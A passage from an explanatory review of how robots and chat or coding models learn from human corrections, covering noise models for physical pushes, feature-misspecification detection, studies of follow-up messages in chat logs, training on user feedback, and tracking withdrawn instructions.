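$$y(t)=\theta(t)+e(t),\qquad e(t)=\varphi\,e(t-1)+w(t)$$

where w is fresh noise and φ says how much of the last error carries over. The filter now estimates θ and e together. Since w(t) really is independent from one correction to the next, the ordinary Kalman equations apply again.

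To see the effect, suppose θ is constant, φ is 0.5, and each error has variance 1. The first push gives a reading of +1 and so does the second. Half of the first error is still present in the second reading, so the filter in effect subtracts half of the first reading from it:

$$y(2)-0.5\,y(1)=0.5\,\theta+w(2)$$

The variance of w is 0.75, so solving for θ gives a reading with variance 0.75/0.25 = 3. The second push and each later one therefore count as a third of an observation. In total, n pushes count as 1 + (n − 1)/3 independent ones, or about n/3 when n is large, so ten pushes count as four. The earlier formula for effective sample size could never give more than two, because it assumed that every pair of corrections was equally correlated. Here an error fades over time, so a push given much later is nearly a fresh judgement.

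If people tend to overshoot and then undershoot, φ is negative. At φ = −0.5, a long run of n corrections gives about as much information as 3n independent ones. Opposite pushes of equal size still cancel at any φ if the prior is centred on zero, so this model doesn't help with retractions. It also has trouble when φ is close to 1, because an error that hardly fades looks the same in the data as a lasting change in what the person wants.

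### Accidental side effects

Noise that goes in all directions averages out, but a person who tips the mug whenever they push it down keeps teaching the robot the same false lesson. In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the robot should assume each push aims to change a single feature. Losey and colleagues derive the rule by asking what an ideal correction would look like. If the person wants to change only weight i, the features of the path should change in the direction J_i, which is how the robot's best path responds to that weight. A less than ideal person produces the feature change ΔΦ with probability

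$$P(\Delta\Phi\mid i)\propto e^{|J_i\cdot\Delta\Phi|}$$

The robot picks the i that makes the observed change most probable. Computing J_i takes too long to do while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature. Under this assumption, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push raises closeness to the table by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, the robot updates only the weight for closeness.

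Twelve people compared the rule that updates one weight at a time with the one that updates every weight. They pushed a seven-jointed arm that was carrying a cup too high above a table. In one task height was the only fault, and in the other the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Updating one weight at a time produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. When both weights were wrong, the robot also ended up with a better estimate. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly worse, possibly because it learns nothing about height from a push that happens to tilt the cup a lot, even if the person was correcting the height.

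One questionnaire item covered compensating corrections, which people make only to repair the effect of an earlier correction. Taken together, answers to this item and two similar ones on undoing and re-teaching significantly favored the one-at-a-time rule. So the rule can reduce dependence between corrections by giving people less to repair. However, it didn't significantly reduce the time people spent or the force they used, and they didn't find mistakes any easier to undo once the robot had made them.

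The rule also learns too little when a person means to change two things with one push. Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, replace the hand-made filter with a learned one. They ask which human actions would bring the estimate closer to the true weights. If g̃ is the update direction, α the step size and e the current error in the weights, the error shrinks whenever

$$\alpha^2\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2-2\alpha\,(e\cdot\tilde g)<0$$

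Before the robot interacts with anyone, they train a neural network to add a correction term to the ordinary update so that this holds for as many simulated actions as possible. The simulated people act noisily, and their preference weights are drawn from a prior over what people are likely to want.

In a study with twelve people and three tasks, this robot learned more accurately and needed less correction time than robots using the one-at-a-time rule or the method for missing features described below. However, its prior included the weights for two of the three tasks, information the other robots didn't have. In the household simulations, the advantage disappeared when the simulated people's wishes didn't match the prior. Such a prior could make it harder for the robot to learn after a change of mind, since Mehta and colleagues warn that a strong learned correction can stop people from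 teaching anything the designer didn't expect. They mention simulations in which people change their preferences halfway through a task, but report no results for them.

### Wishes the robot has no feature for

All of these rules assume that some setting of the weights describes what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that also estimates whether this is true. The noisily rational model has a parameter β, which measures how closely people's actions follow their reward. At β = 0 they act at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best action. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the weights and call it situational confidence. If a person's actions look random under every setting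 of the weights, the robot probably lacks a feature the person cares about.

Estimating β and θ together takes too long for a moving arm, so the method for pushes estimates β first. It takes the change in features that the push caused and computes the gentlest push, u*, that would have caused the same change. If u is the actual push, k the number of joint forces and λ the cost of effort, then

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

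Take an arm with seven joints, λ = 1 and a push whose squared force is 10. If the gentlest equivalent push would have needed 9.5, β̂ is 7. If it would have needed only 3, β̂ is 0.5. Someone who pushes mostly sideways, and lowers the mug slightly as they do so, was probably not trying to lower it. The robot then scales down the ordinary update. Written for rewards, the rule is

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\,q^t\left[\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\right]$$

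where q^t is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. To turn β̂ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told which feature to correct, so they knew in each case whether the robot had that feature.

Twelve other people then taught the robot in four tasks. Scaling the updates significantly reduced how far the path fell short of the ideal when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Without the feature, the robot couldn't learn what people wanted, but scaling kept it from learning something false, and people reported less need to undo their corrections.

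The robot also ignores new forces while it replans, and the person usually feels the arm change course and stops pushing. Bobu and colleagues mention this as a practical detail, but it also keeps one long push from being counted in the sum as dozens of observations.

A robot can still fail to notice that it lacks a feature. In a separate test with full demonstrations, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own body, a goal the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues add that the method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act, and they leave the case of people changing their minds to later work.

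A change of mind might leave β̂ high. If a person pushes the mug straight down on Monday and straight up on Tuesday, each push is an efficient way to change a feature the robot knows. The person would seem erratic only if the robot fitted one set of weights to both days. A milder case of this occurred when twelve people showed the robot how to avoid the laptop. One good demonstration alone supported a β of 100, but all twelve together supported a β of about 1, because two of the paths had come too close to the laptop.

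### How noisy to assume people are

The same parameter, β, matters even when the robot has all the features it needs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared a default β of 1 with one fitted to each person in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. To fit β, they gave each person a known reward to pursue and chose the value that made that person's behaviour most probable.

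Setting β too high was much worse than setting it too low. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. If they sometimes choose badly, assuming a high β makes those mistakes look nearly impossible under the true reward, so the robot infers a false reward under which they look sensible. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad choice under the true reward has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

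In the user study, seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the steering and didn't worsen what it learned from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not with those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The experiments covered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not pushes on a robot's arm, so how much fitting β would help with pushes is unknown.

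Fitting β doesn't correct for the assumption that corrections are independent. If every correction in the calibration data appeared five times, the robot would fit the same β as before and still count every later judgement five times. To detect the repetition, the designer would have to check how errors relate to one another, which the model with persistent errors takes into account.

### Adding words

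A push on its own often can't show which of two features the person meant to change, but a few words can. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, have the robot listen while the person pushes. One language model reads the utterance and marks the features it concerns. Another estimates how far each weight should move, μ_i, and how confident it is in that number. For feature i, the new weight is

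$$\hat\theta_i^{t+1}=\hat\theta_i^t+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

ΔΦ_i is the change that the push caused in the feature. The variance σ_i² is small when the language model is confident. The prior's precision, Λ_i, is low for features the words concern and high for all others.

Suppose a person says "keep it low" while pushing a mug down, and tips it slightly. The push raises closeness to the table by 0.3, and the words suggest raising the weight on closeness by 0.8. With Λ = 1 and high confidence in the language model's output (σ² = 0.1), the weight goes up by 0.75, almost entirely because of the words. With low confidence (σ² = 10), it goes up by 0.35, mostly because of the push. The words don't mention tilt, so Λ for tilt might be 100. Even if the push also changed tilt by 0.3, the weight on tilt would move by only 0.003.

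The abstract reports that the method cuts reward-learning error by over 70%, but that figure comes from simulation, and the reduction varies between tasks. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error fell from 0.59 with pushes alone to 0.08 (87%). In the simulated arm task, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04 (56%). Twelve expert users also taught an arm better with words than without. When fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.46 (21%). That difference was significant (p = 0.040), and the method also did significantly better than a version that used the words without the steering (0.57). In simulation, words alone had done about as well as both together, but real people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one of the car's features.

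One participant told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering it towards the obstacle by mistake, and the words kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson. The conflict was within a single correction, and the participant's words made it clear that the steering was the accident. Abi Nader and colleagues haven't measured how reliably the method handles such contradictions.

The method doesn't account for changes of mind, because it assumes that preferences stay fixed within an episode. The experiments couldn't have tested such changes, since participants saw the behaviour they were supposed to teach beforehand. In practice the robot can follow a change, because the prior is equally loose at each correction and the steps don't shrink. But the language models receive only the current push, the current weights and a description of the scene. Without a record of earlier corrections,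 they couldn't work out what "Put it back how it was" refers to.

The update also adds the push and the words as if they were independent evidence, even though the language models use the push's effect to interpret the words. If someone says only "stay away!", the models need the push to infer what to avoid, so the push influences the weight through both ΔΦ and μ. Recording, transcription and two calls to a language model take about three to six seconds, which is long enough to encourage repeated pushes.

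### Which causes can be told apart

A single correction seldom settles why it conflicts with an earlier one. Later corrections help, because the four causes leave different traces.

| Cause | What later corrections tend to look like | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wishes | They keep asking for the new behaviour | An error that persists |
| Noise | They scatter around the old behaviour | A brief change of mind |
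| Side effect | It recurs with the same kind of push, and the person often repairs it | A wish about a second feature |
| Missing feature | They differ from one situation to another | A change of mind that comes and goes |

The last row covers the child's hand on the table. A robot that can't detect the child will infer that the person wants mugs low in the morning and high in the afternoon. No amount of data about pushes and paths will correct this mistake unless the robot also records something that varies with the child's presence.

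Telling changed wishes from noise is easier, but the answer depends heavily on whether errors persist. Suppose a robot is sure that a person's weight on closeness was +1, and then receives one or more readings of −1 in a row. Beforehand, it thinks there is a 5% chance that the person has just changed their mind. If they have, the new weight could be anything on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each error again has variance 1. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the person has changed their mind:

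| Readings of −1 in a row | Independent errors | Half of each error carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 54% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 40% |

A robot that wrongly assumes errors are independent would accept a change of mind after three pushes that could easily be one long mistake. It would estimate a 12% chance of guessing wrong, when persistent errors make the chance 40%. It would also stop asking too early because of this low estimate. If both kinds of wrong guess are equally harmful, asking is worthwhile when the harm from interrupting is less than the chance of guessing wrong times the harm from a wrong guess.

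Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when its confidence is low for every candidate θ, and that an assistive robot could discard such a correction. Their rule would catch many missing features, but it would miss a clean reversal that the robot's features explain well. A robot would detect the reversal if it compared its explanation of the latest corrections with its explanation of the whole history.

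The form of the question matters too. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very noisily, a well-chosen comparison between two paths is more informative than a full demonstration. With such a teacher, a robot should therefore show two paths and ask which is better. But the answer reveals only what the person wants now. To find out whether the old preference still holds in other situations, the robot would have to ask something like "Higher from now on, or just this time?"

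## What do follow-up messages in chat reveal, and can models be trained on them?

People who correct a chat model usually write down what they want changed, whereas a push seldom shows why the person gave it. Many people send these corrections unpaid, so several research groups have tried to turn them into training data.

### What people write after the first reply

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the user messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Kireyev also used.

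| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the opening request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| The opening request again, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

People tried again about 25 times as often as they expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of their messages.

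GPT-4o classified each message using only the opening request and the message itself. If a conversation began with "plot sales", it would have to classify "undo the log scale" without the user's earlier request for a log scale. The labels therefore record whether a message returns to the opening task, but not which earlier correction it refines, repairs or withdraws. That relation is easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and later complained, "i said 2000 + word", which is worded as a repetition but changes the request from 2,000 words to at least 2,000.

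Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read whole conversations instead. They took 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people mostly test chat models, and labelled every user message after the first. Their labels distinguish praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. They write that feedback makes up more than half of the messages in later turns. Their counts by position are higher, with feedback in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth turn onwards.

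At the other end, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, found that about 10% of 159,134 WildChat queries asked for some form of refinement. The three groups studied different samples and defined "feedback" differently, and estimates of how often people correct a chat model depend heavily on that definition.

None of these labels shows whether users got what they wanted. For *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students submitted ChatGPT conversations of their choice over two weeks, with notes on what they had wanted and how it went. Of the 194 usable conversations, those with follow-up messages failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those with a single message. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. Still, 70% of the conversations with follow-ups succeeded, so a follow-up is only weak evidence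 that something went wrong.

### How developers correct coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands over long sessions, which gives developers many occasions to correct them. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. They stepped in mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction.

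*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, which supplied most of the data, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. The researchers used a language model to sort whole sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details while keeping a stable goal. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal midway, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Most series of corrections in this dataset therefore probably refine a single aim. But a developer can also withdraw one instruction without changing the session's goal, and these categories don't capture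 that.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched 16,000 agent sessions, a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for words that signal a correction. It found such words in 38.7% of sessions with several user messages and in 2.0% of sessions with only one. This gap could arise even if one correction didn't make another more likely, because more messages give a user more chances to correct. A user with a constant 2% chance of correcting at every message would correct at least once in 18% of sessions of median length (10 messages) and in 41% of sessions of mean length (25.8 messages).

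About 7,000 of the roughly 12,000 corrections that Lv and colleagues could assign to a type concerned context that the agent had lost. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller share in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They had a language model read each of 20,574 sessions as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only next to an instruction in the third. The model identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something, and attributed 4.3% of them to lost context and 36.5% to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. The two causes are hard to tell apart when an agent ignores something from six messages ago, and a keyword search may classify such cases differently from a model that reads the whole session.

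### Counting corrections and measuring dependence

Nearly all these figures are counts, which show that corrections are common but not that one correction changes the probability of another. *Programming by Chat* comes closer to showing this, as do the study by Tang and colleagues and a study of how people phrase their requests.

*Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 sessions in code editors and sorts messages into 20 kinds. For every kind, a message was 1.80 to 17.36 times as likely to follow another of the same kind as chance would predict. Requests to modify the agent's work came in runs of up to 27 messages, with an average of 1.57. About 30% of these runs went beyond one message. If the chance of another request stayed at 30% after each message, the average run would be 1.43 messages. An average of 1.57 means the chance rises to about 47% once someone has made two requests in a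 row. Either one modification tends to lead to another, or some developers and tasks need more of them.

Tang and colleagues found that if a developer objected to something in one session, the probability of an objection in the next session on the same project was 51.9%, compared with 33.6% otherwise. The same kinds of failure also tended to recur. A difficult project would produce this pattern even if each complaint had no influence on the next.

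People also carry habits of phrasing from one conversation to the next. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations. On average, the regular users settled on two to four ways of wording a request within about five conversations, although they kept bringing new tasks. Those who had written "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for the rest. The gradual settling disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it isn't just a result of comparing more messages.

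It is less clear whether early wording causes later wording. Zhu and colleagues fitted a model with a separate baseline for each person, to allow for people who are polite by nature. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each person, so the model can't fully separate a new habit from an old one. The study also covers only opening messages, so it found dependence between conversations, not between corrections.

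None of these studies holds both the user's wishes and the model's latest reply fixed, so they don't test conditional independence. A long run of complaints could come from a user who judges each bad reply on its own.

### One conversation, several training sets

Suppose a user sends a chat model four messages: "plot sales", "label the axes", "use a log scale", and "undo the log scale, keep the labels". The model does as asked each time, so its fourth plot is the same as its second, and the user leaves. The user evidently wants labels, and has tried and rejected a log scale for these data. What a model learns from this depends on where its developers cut the conversation.

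| Source of training data | What the conversation contributes | Where the method cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or complaint at each turn | The plain, labelled and log plots were all bad | After every reply |
| Each reply compared with the next one | Labelled beats plain, log beats labelled, labelled beats log | Around each pair of replies |
| A rewrite based on the next message | "Use a log scale" calls for a plot without one | After the next message |
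| The final accepted reply | "Plot sales" calls for a labelled plot | It keeps the outcome and drops the steps |
| A rewrite based on the full history | "Plot sales" calls for a labelled plot, and this user rejected a log scale | At the end of the conversation |

Judging replies by complaints alone marks the labelled plot as a failure, even though the user ended up with it. If the user had added "thanks", the same plot would count once as bad and once as good. Comparing neighbouring replies at least identifies the labels as an improvement. But the preference for log over labelled and the later preference for labelled over log cancel, like the contradictory labels discussed earlier, so the reward model learns that the scale doesn't matter. The contradiction disappears if the reward model is also given the conversation up to each reply, because the log plot was better just after the user asked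 for it and worse once the user had taken the request back.

A rewrite based only on the next message can also train the model to disobey an earlier request. The developer shows a language model the log plot and the message "undo the log scale, keep the labels", and asks for a better reply. The language model returns a labelled plot with an ordinary scale. Training then pairs this plot with the earlier request, "use a log scale", even though the log plot was a good reply to it. In the last message, the user was correcting their own instruction.

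Training only on the final reply, the equivalent of learning from a robot's final path, avoids this. The three follow-ups no longer count as three separate pieces of evidence, and the temporary switch to a log scale does no harm. But this method assumes that the user was satisfied, and it treats everything in the final plot as something they wanted, even a colour scheme they only put up with.

A rewrite based on the full history can fix remaining faults and keep a note that the user rejected the log scale. To do this, the rewriting model has to detect that the last message withdraws the one before it and identify which of the user's wishes would apply to other people who ask for a sales plot.

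### Results of training on follow-ups

Liu and colleagues tested training on users' praise and complaints with KTO, a method that makes replies marked good more likely and replies marked bad less likely. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the small open model Vicuna-7B scored 6.09 before training and 6.09 or 6.15 afterwards, depending on the source of the conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3. A second small model, Mistral-7B, improved, though in one case hardly at all. Praise was a doubtful signal because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

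The researchers then tried to use what users asked for in their complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, a single exchange (a request, the reply and the user's complaint) and had it rewrite the reply. For comparison, they also had it answer the same requests without seeing the old reply or the complaint. They fine-tuned the small models on 20,000 conversations in each condition.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: fresh reply | MT-Bench: rewrite | WildBench: fresh reply | WildBench: rewrite |
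|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said follows clear instructions less closely.

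Another of their results fits this explanation. A reward model preferred the rewrite to the fresh reply in 48% of LMSYS cases when it was given both the request and the complaint, but in 19% when it was given only the request. The rewrite answers something the user hadn't yet asked for, and the model in training has no information about why it is the right answer. The retracted log scale is an extreme case of the same mismatch.

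The training data were also noisy. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither, and the researchers relied on such automatic labels to collect their training examples. They acknowledge that they weighted feedback equally wherever it occurred and always tied it to the latest reply, even though a user may be revising an earlier one.

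*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without a rewrite. The model computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of its old reply is, first as usual and then with the user's next message in view. If x is the prompt, o the next message and y_i the i-th token, the token's score is in essence

$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a longer answer, and replies "I said YES or NO only". The extra words are unlikely in light of that reply, so training discourages them. This works well when a user repeats an instruction that the model ignored. But when a user retracts an instruction that the model followed, the method would discourage the tokens that complied with it.

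Jin and colleagues kept more of the history. They gave their model, Llama-3.1-8B, the conversation before the reply and a summary of how the user likes to be answered, drawn from that user's other conversations. The model revised its reply in light of the follow-up. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, to train the model to prefer the revision to the original.

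In a test covering 100 users, OpenAI's o3 judged new replies against ChatGPT's original ones. Training with the users' corrections raised the win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, but a model trained on replies written without the old reply or the feedback reached 46.3%. The corrections therefore account for at most 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, and the rest came from other parts of the training procedure. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single requests, the two models scored 35.2% and 34.7%, up from 20.9%. The advantage from the corrections was also smaller on follow-ups, where earlier messages matter most, than on opening messages (4.0 points versus 9.8).

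The researchers' other method doesn't need follow-up messages. The model writes 64 candidate replies to a request, and a reward model that is given the summary of the user's preferences picks the best and the worst. This method reached 51.3%, compared with 47.9% without the summary. Ten people compared replies and preferred each of the two trained models to the original Llama in more than 70% of cases.

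The summary carries information from one conversation to the next, unlike any of the methods Liu and colleagues tested. Within a conversation, though, each follow-up still produces its own preference pair. Jin and colleagues left out conversations with more than ten turns, although feedback is most frequent late in a conversation. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's to avoid training on another company's output. As a result, a user's complaint about a ChatGPT reply was treated as evidence about a Llama reply the user had never seen.

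The rewriting method gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One filter discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original reply. Jin and colleagues list feedback "inconsistent with earlier requests" among the noise to remove. A retraction is by definition inconsistent with an earlier request, so a filter that works as intended may remove retractions before the model can learn from them.

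They also compared conversations from 1,268 users with a dataset of equal size from only ten users, and the model learned more from the larger group. This fits the earlier argument about clustered data, but more users also bring more varied requests, which could also explain the result.

### Whether feedback adds information

If the corrections add so little, the model may be able to find the faults itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that it often can't, and that the usual tests hide this. They made four faulty versions of the answer to each of 500 hard questions: one swapped cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name and one reversed a logical condition. A simulated user then pointed out the error. The researchers also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Two models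 revised each answer with and without the feedback.

| | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted errors, small model | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real complaints, large model | 89% | 70% |
| Real complaints, small model | 53% | 26% |

Feedback helped every time, though the paper's title overstates the result for the large model, which fixed most of the problems without it. The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. The language model used to judge whether each revision had dealt with the problem agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

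Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. With real complaints, it chose the working revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, and some of the remaining verdicts were ties. With planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. Liu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues relied on language models as judges, so their tests may understate what the feedback contributed. The filter used by Jin and colleagues has the same weakness, since a reward model that can't recognise a real fix may discard the most informative corrections. But the experiment only covers revisions of single answers, and a complaint can help a model repair one reply without making it better at the next request.

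Lee and colleagues found an even larger gap between revising with and without help. Each of their 1,000 problems comes with a checklist of about ten requirements. When told which items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth attempt. Without that help, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of 2025, scored about 31% and gained only 1.8 points over five attempts. The feedback in this test depends only on the checklist and the current answer, so the corrections are conditionally independent by construction. They also never conflict. Success here shows that models can work through a list of compatible corrections, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle a user who asks for a log scale and then takes it back.

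Corrections also differ in whom they apply to. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a model shouldn't learn from this that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to screen real feedback, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of its classifications. The remaining feedback may still be useful to a learner that keeps a record for each user.

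### People who say nothing

All these methods except the one based on summaries of users' preferences need a follow-up message, and most satisfied people don't send one. Suppose 100 people ask for a sales plot and get one with a linear scale. Ninety are satisfied and leave, and ten ask for a log scale. A learner that uses only follow-up messages records ten preferences for the log scale and none against it, so it learns to give everyone a log scale.

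Counting silence as approval would fix this example, but people also leave when they give up. In the data of Ojewale and colleagues, about 75 conversations had no follow-up, and about nine of those failed. A learner that relies on complaints would miss these nine, which were a fifth of all the failures. The success rate was 77% across all conversations and only rose to 88% among those where the user was silent after the first reply. The last reply of a longer conversation is even less likely to have succeeded, because 30% of the conversations with follow-ups failed. One student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another sent sixteen follow-ups, rated the conversation four out of five, and mentioned only in a private note that about a tenth of the answers had been inaccurate. These students chose which conversations to report, so the percentages wouldn't carry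 over to other users. To treat silence as weak evidence, a learner would need such rates for its own users and tasks.

Developers also correct an agent's code without telling the agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that they fix code by hand when the change is simple or when they expect further prompting to be inefficient. If they expect this because earlier corrections failed, then those earlier corrections determine whether the next one appears in the chat log. When a log ends after two complaints, the agent may have fixed the problem or the developer may have taken over. Tang and colleagues saw a clear resolution in only 9.33% of their episodes. They warn that their data leaves out repairs developers made without telling the agent, and that it is more likely to miss small coding errors than violations of an instruction.

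Some of these silent corrections can be seen in the code that developers save. Baumann and colleagues linked each session to the code that the developer finally saved to the project. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote was saved, and developers had removed or left out most of the rest. A learner with access to both records could detect corrections that nobody typed into the chat. The reasons for them would still be uncertain, because a deleted function looks the same in the records whether it was wrong or no longer needed.

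## Can a chat model keep track of instructions that are revised or withdrawn?

Before developers train on a conversation, the model has to track which of the user's requests still apply so that it can answer the next message correctly. In the sales-plot example, the user asked for a log scale and then withdrew the request, so the next plot should have an ordinary scale. But the model may still suggest a log scale for other data, because the user hasn't banned them.

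### Withdrawing a request and reversing it

Belief-revision theory, the study of how to change a set of beliefs consistently, distinguishes contraction from revision. Contraction means giving up a belief without accepting its opposite. For example, someone who learns that the opening hours in a shop window are years out of date may stop believing that the shop opens on Sundays, but have no view on whether it does. Revision means accepting a new belief and giving up whatever conflicts with it, as when the same person finds the door locked on a Sunday and comes to believe that the shop doesn't open on Sundays.

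Withdrawing an instruction also differs from reversing it. After "use a table", the message "you don't have to use a table" allows either a table or a paragraph, while "don't use a table" allows only a paragraph. As the earlier example with a single reward weight showed, a learner that treats a withdrawal as an opposite correction wrongly becomes more confident that the person is indifferent.

What a withdrawal changes also depends on what else supports the same conclusion. Suppose a user wants a report kept to one page because the printer is low on ink, and has also mentioned that the client accepts only one page. When the user refills the printer, the first reason disappears but the limit still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models notice this. If E₀ is the original evidence and R the part that the user withdraws, the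 right answer is whatever follows from

$$E_1=E_0\setminus R$$

In the simplest test, ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters chose among three candidates. The rule was to take the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. The models first correctly chose the candidate with priority. The next message withdrew that priority. In half the cases, the same candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

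The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same, or 74.5% if they wrote a short explanation first. Some explanations left the original candidate out of the comparison, as if the message had disqualified that candidate. Two tests of logical reasoning showed the same bias, but in a test of tracking a changing situation, models that answered directly did worse when the answer should have changed.

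Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning five of them on the candidate test raised it by 44.5 points on that test and by 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tests, so most of what they learned was specific to that test.

A withdrawn instruction is also different from a low-priority one. Developers often rank instructions by source, with the operator's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool output. A low-ranked instruction still applies unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it. If a user asks for a risk note and then withdraws the request, the model should leave the note out even when no other instruction conflicts with it.

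### Requests that arrive in pieces

Models lose track of requests even when the user never takes anything back. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. One conversation opened by asking how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how many snowballs he wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

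When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the text had lost little information. The models also kept most of their ability when the pieces came in separate messages, since their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early, and then built on that answer after the user had supplied the details.

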